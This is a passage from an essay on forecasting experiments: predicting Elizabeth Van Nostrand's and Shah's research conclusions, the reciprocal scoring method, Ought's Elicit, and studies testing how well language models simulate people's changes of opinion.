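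Shah's round couldn't test any of this, because everyone knew he would study the question. Random checks also catch few mistakes. If two of the ten predicted posteriors are badly wrong, checking one at random has a 20% chance of finding a bad one.

### Predicting Elizabeth Van Nostrand's conclusions

An earlier project, described in *[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, did use random checks. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking the accuracy of books, picked ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of industrialisation in Western Europe. One was that pre-industrial Britain had a legal climate more favourable to industrialisation than continental Europe. She rated each claim's importance from 1 to 10 and spent three minutes on a prior, which was a distribution from 0% to 100% over the probability she expected to give the claim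 after ten more hours of research.

Forecasters then predicted the distribution she would give after about 45 minutes of research. The first group had 19 people, mostly recruited through effective altruism events and forecasting sites, and some were very experienced. They received a base fee plus a bonus for beating the group's combined forecast. The organisers later repeated the exercise with online crowdworkers, paid about $15 an hour.

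Van Nostrand used a random number generator to choose eight of the ten claims, and spent six hours on them. She could read the forecasters' sources and arguments, but not their predictions or overall opinions, which the organisers had removed. For the claim about the legal climate, for example, they deleted a commenter's remark that it seemed "more likely to be true than not" and kept the points about the English Civil War and the Glorious Revolution. After settling on her answers, she was allowed to read everything and revise them, but she changed none.

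The first group's combined forecast had an average log score of −0.5, where zero is perfect. This is roughly the score for giving a 70% probability to something that then happens. Van Nostrand's own priors and the crowdworkers both scored about −4, which is like giving it 5%. The first group beat the crowdworkers on every claim, but the crowdworkers didn't know whose judgment they were predicting and put in less effort.

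The organisers compared the forecasters with Van Nostrand's own research on information gained and on cost, treating the mean of her final distribution as the truth. A forecast from the first group provided a little under 90% as much information as asking her directly and cost 120% as much, even without counting the organisers' time, so its ratio of benefit to cost was about 0.73. The crowdworkers' information gain was negative because their forecasts gave less probability to her eventual answer than her priors did.

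The first group might have been much cheaper with fewer people, because most of the gain came from the first two forecasts on each claim. Two forecasters would cost, on average, about 13% as much as Van Nostrand, so they would break even by providing about 13% of the information her study did. But the first person to forecast was often one of the best, so two typical forecasters might not do as well. Two earlier trials, with about a tenth of the effort, also produced poor predictions of her conclusions.

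The organisers suspected that the forecasters had helped mainly by adding uncertainty. Van Nostrand's three-minute priors may have been too narrow, in which case she could have gained part of the benefit without their help by widening all her priors.

The project still provides evidence that is missing from Shah's round. It includes the score for predicting no change, which the forecasters beat by a wide margin, as well as their costs and how much each extra forecast helped. To test whether Van Nostrand's conclusions were stable, the organisers also had her spend another three hours on each of two claims and reread her notes on the others a week later. Her answers were highly consistent. Shah drew his posterior only once, so nobody knows how much it would have changed a week later.

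### Influence, shared errors and a single researcher

Each project tested only one researcher. Eight claims are a better test than Shah's single question, but all eight came from the same book, and one person judged them all. Both researchers had also published a lot of reasoning that forecasters could use. A researcher who rarely explains how they reach their views would probably be harder to predict.

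Forecasters who always predicted a small change could also score well on average but miss the most valuable results. Most questions may resemble Shah's, where reading the thread changed his view only moderately, but a few may resemble Shlegeris's, where one calculation overturned the prior. A researcher could quickly spot a calculation like that by skimming, but skimming helps less when the decisive argument is long or technical.

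Shah also read the forecasts before drawing his posterior, because entrants posted them in the same thread as their arguments. If he moved towards the numbers he saw, the forecasts partly caused the result they were supposed to predict. The filter in the Van Nostrand project only reduced this problem, because forecasters still chose much of the evidence she read. The organisers proposed repeating the test on questions with known answers and not showing the judge any comments.

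Hiding every number would have a drawback too, because Shah would have found commenters' own probabilities helpful. A simple compromise would be to let people post their arguments and beliefs in the thread, but keep their predictions of Shah's posterior sealed until he has drawn it. Entrants could still try to argue him towards their predictions.

Rewarding forecasters for matching Shah's mistakes also matters more under the one-in-ten plan, because he would adopt those mistakes without studying the question. The prize for comments gives an entrant who knows better a reason to post the evidence, but Shah might miss its importance if he only skims it. Collecting each forecaster's own belief alongside the prediction would help, because Shah could then spend his time on questions where someone who predicts him well disagrees with him.

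The organisers of the Van Nostrand project assumed that she was unbiased, so even mistakes that forecasters shared with her count as information. The better-performing group came largely from communities close to hers, so it may have shared some of her biases as well as her knowledge.

### Reciprocal scoring

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed replacing the single researcher with a group. Their method divides forecasters with strong records into separate teams and rewards each person for predicting the other team's median forecast. They intended it for questions nobody can settle soon, such as how many people pandemics will kill in the next century.

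Under this rule, forecasters can score well by agreeing on an answer without doing the research. If everyone enters zero deaths, everyone predicts the others perfectly. Karger and colleagues argue that this strategy fails if forecasters know that at least one participant will do the research properly, and if they also expect careful researchers to reach similar answers.

In their model, a forecaster wants to be close to the truth, θ, and to the average of the other forecasts, f̄. If α is how much she cares about the truth and π is the size of the prize for agreement, her best forecast is

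f = (α E[θ] + π E[f̄]) / (α + π)

where E[θ] is her own estimate and E[f̄] is what she expects the others to say. If she thinks they are unbiased, the two are equal and she reports her honest estimate. But suppose her estimate is 100, she expects the others to say 140, and agreement matters three times as much to her as the truth. She should then enter (100 + 3 × 140) / 4 = 130. This is the problem of matching Shah's mistakes again, and a bigger prize makes it worse. Karger and colleagues' remedy is to choose forecasters whose records give nobody much reason to expect a bias.

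Private information poses a similar problem, since a forecaster should ignore a fact that the other team won't find. Larger teams are less likely to miss such a fact. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. In Shah's round, an entrant could tell him the fact, but then the forecasters were influencing the conclusion they were trying to predict. Reciprocal scoring avoids that by keeping the teams apart, but this also prevents them from correcting each other's mistakes.

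Karger and colleagues tested the incentive in June 2021 with ten questions about the end of that month, on subjects such as COVID-19, the weather and oil prices. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group could win $100 bonuses for forecasts closest to the actual outcomes, and another for forecasts closest to those of 17 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. The third group's bonuses were awarded at random. The table gives median errors on a standardised scale, where lower is better.

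| Group | Error of the median forecast | Error across the whole distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for matching outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Rewarded for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Random bonuses | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

People who predicted the superforecasters' forecasts did about as well on the median as people who predicted the outcomes. The first group did slightly but significantly worse across the whole distribution, which is what Shah's forecasters had to predict. Both groups clearly beat the people who received random bonuses.

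This is good evidence that predicting an opinion can produce accurate forecasts of the world, at least over a few weeks and when the opinion is that of good forecasters. Shah had no comparable record on questions about AGI researchers' views decades ahead. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend the method for threats to humanity's survival, and argue that it would be worth using even if it improved forecasts only one to five years ahead.

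### Ought's later forecasting work

Ought planned to spend 10 to 15 hours in total on the forecasts it offered the public during Shah's round. Its staff had to guess at facts the askers already knew. A man who taught people to overcome procrastination said a revenue forecast was better than he had expected but wrongly assumed he would sell only to effective altruists. A parent waiting for a baby's passport received a median date of 3 October 2020 and said this matched expectations. The forecast would have been accurate as a prediction of the parent's opinion, but the passport came on 7 August, about eight weeks before the median date.

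Ought then helped run a public thread on when human-level AI would arrive, which *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread* summarises. Fourteen people posted distributions, with medians ranging from 2030 to after 2100 and a combined median of 2047. Participants gave their own views rather than predicting someone else's, but the thread shows how strongly other people's curves can affect a person's forecast. Ethan Perez, who had won the prediction prize in Shah's round, said he would have changed his forecast more if Elicit had made it easy to average his curve with others. An average that gave 60% weight to another participant's curve moved his median from 2046 to 2040, and he said this average represented his beliefs better.

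Ought's *Beta test GPT-3 based research assistant* describes how, by December 2020, the organisation was using the language model GPT-3 to help forecasters find relevant publications. A user gave the model a few examples of a task, and Ought's tool Elicit could then repeat it across thousands of documents. After Elicit turned to literature review, Ought said it wanted to supervise the steps of the tool's reasoning instead of judging only the results. Researchers using such a tool still draw their own conclusions, so nobody has to predict them.

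### Language models as the forecasters

Language models could save most of the hours forecasters spend. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) describes a future Elicit tailored to each user. For the one-in-ten plan, such a system would have to predict what a particular person will conclude after reading particular arguments, and a model that is excellent at forecasting events could still be bad at this.

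Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test, in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. They asked 391 people in Britain for their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Participants then read three Reddit comments on each topic and gave their view again. Six language models predicted each person's second answer from the same comments, their first answer, and a profile of their demographics and personality.

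The average error ranged from 0.64 points for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.90 for Llama 3.3. Five of the six models had no significant overall bias, but only because their errors about different people largely cancelled out. The models predicted small changes too often, whereas people usually either kept their first answer or moved further than the models expected. Copying the first answer is therefore a strong baseline, as copying the prior was in Shah's round, and an average error of 0.64 doesn't show that a model can beat it.

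The models were also bad at predicting which comments a person would find convincing. Perez had the same trouble when he used upvotes to guess what would persuade Shah. When the models had to infer a person's first answer from the profile, they also failed to predict the second answer, so a researcher using the one-in-ten plan would probably still have to write a prior for every question.

Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *DEBATE*, gave models more information about the people they simulated. They recorded discussions among 2,788 people in groups of four, along with each person's private opinion before and after. They then gave each simulated participant the real person's demographics, first opinion and written reasons for it. The simulated groups moved towards agreement much more than the real ones. Training three small models on other groups' discussions reduced this, but the models'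 opinions still didn't change the way people's did.

Newer models have also failed to predict how a whole group's opinion would change. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) used simulated citizens based on 498 real survey records to simulate a South Korean deliberation about whether to finish two nuclear reactors. Among real participants who took a side, support for finishing them was 59.3% before the final three-day session and 59.2% after it. With all six models, including GPT-6 Sol, the simulated groups ended with a majority against. The results were similar when the simulated citizens couldn't see what the others said, which means that much of the change wasn't caused by the others' arguments.

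None of these experiments gave a model anything like Shah's years of newsletters and detailed notes on his prior, so a model with that material might predict him better than it would predict a stranger from a short profile. Training a model on his past changes of mind would be harder. If he studies one question in ten, the model would have only ten of his posteriors to learn from after a hundred questions.
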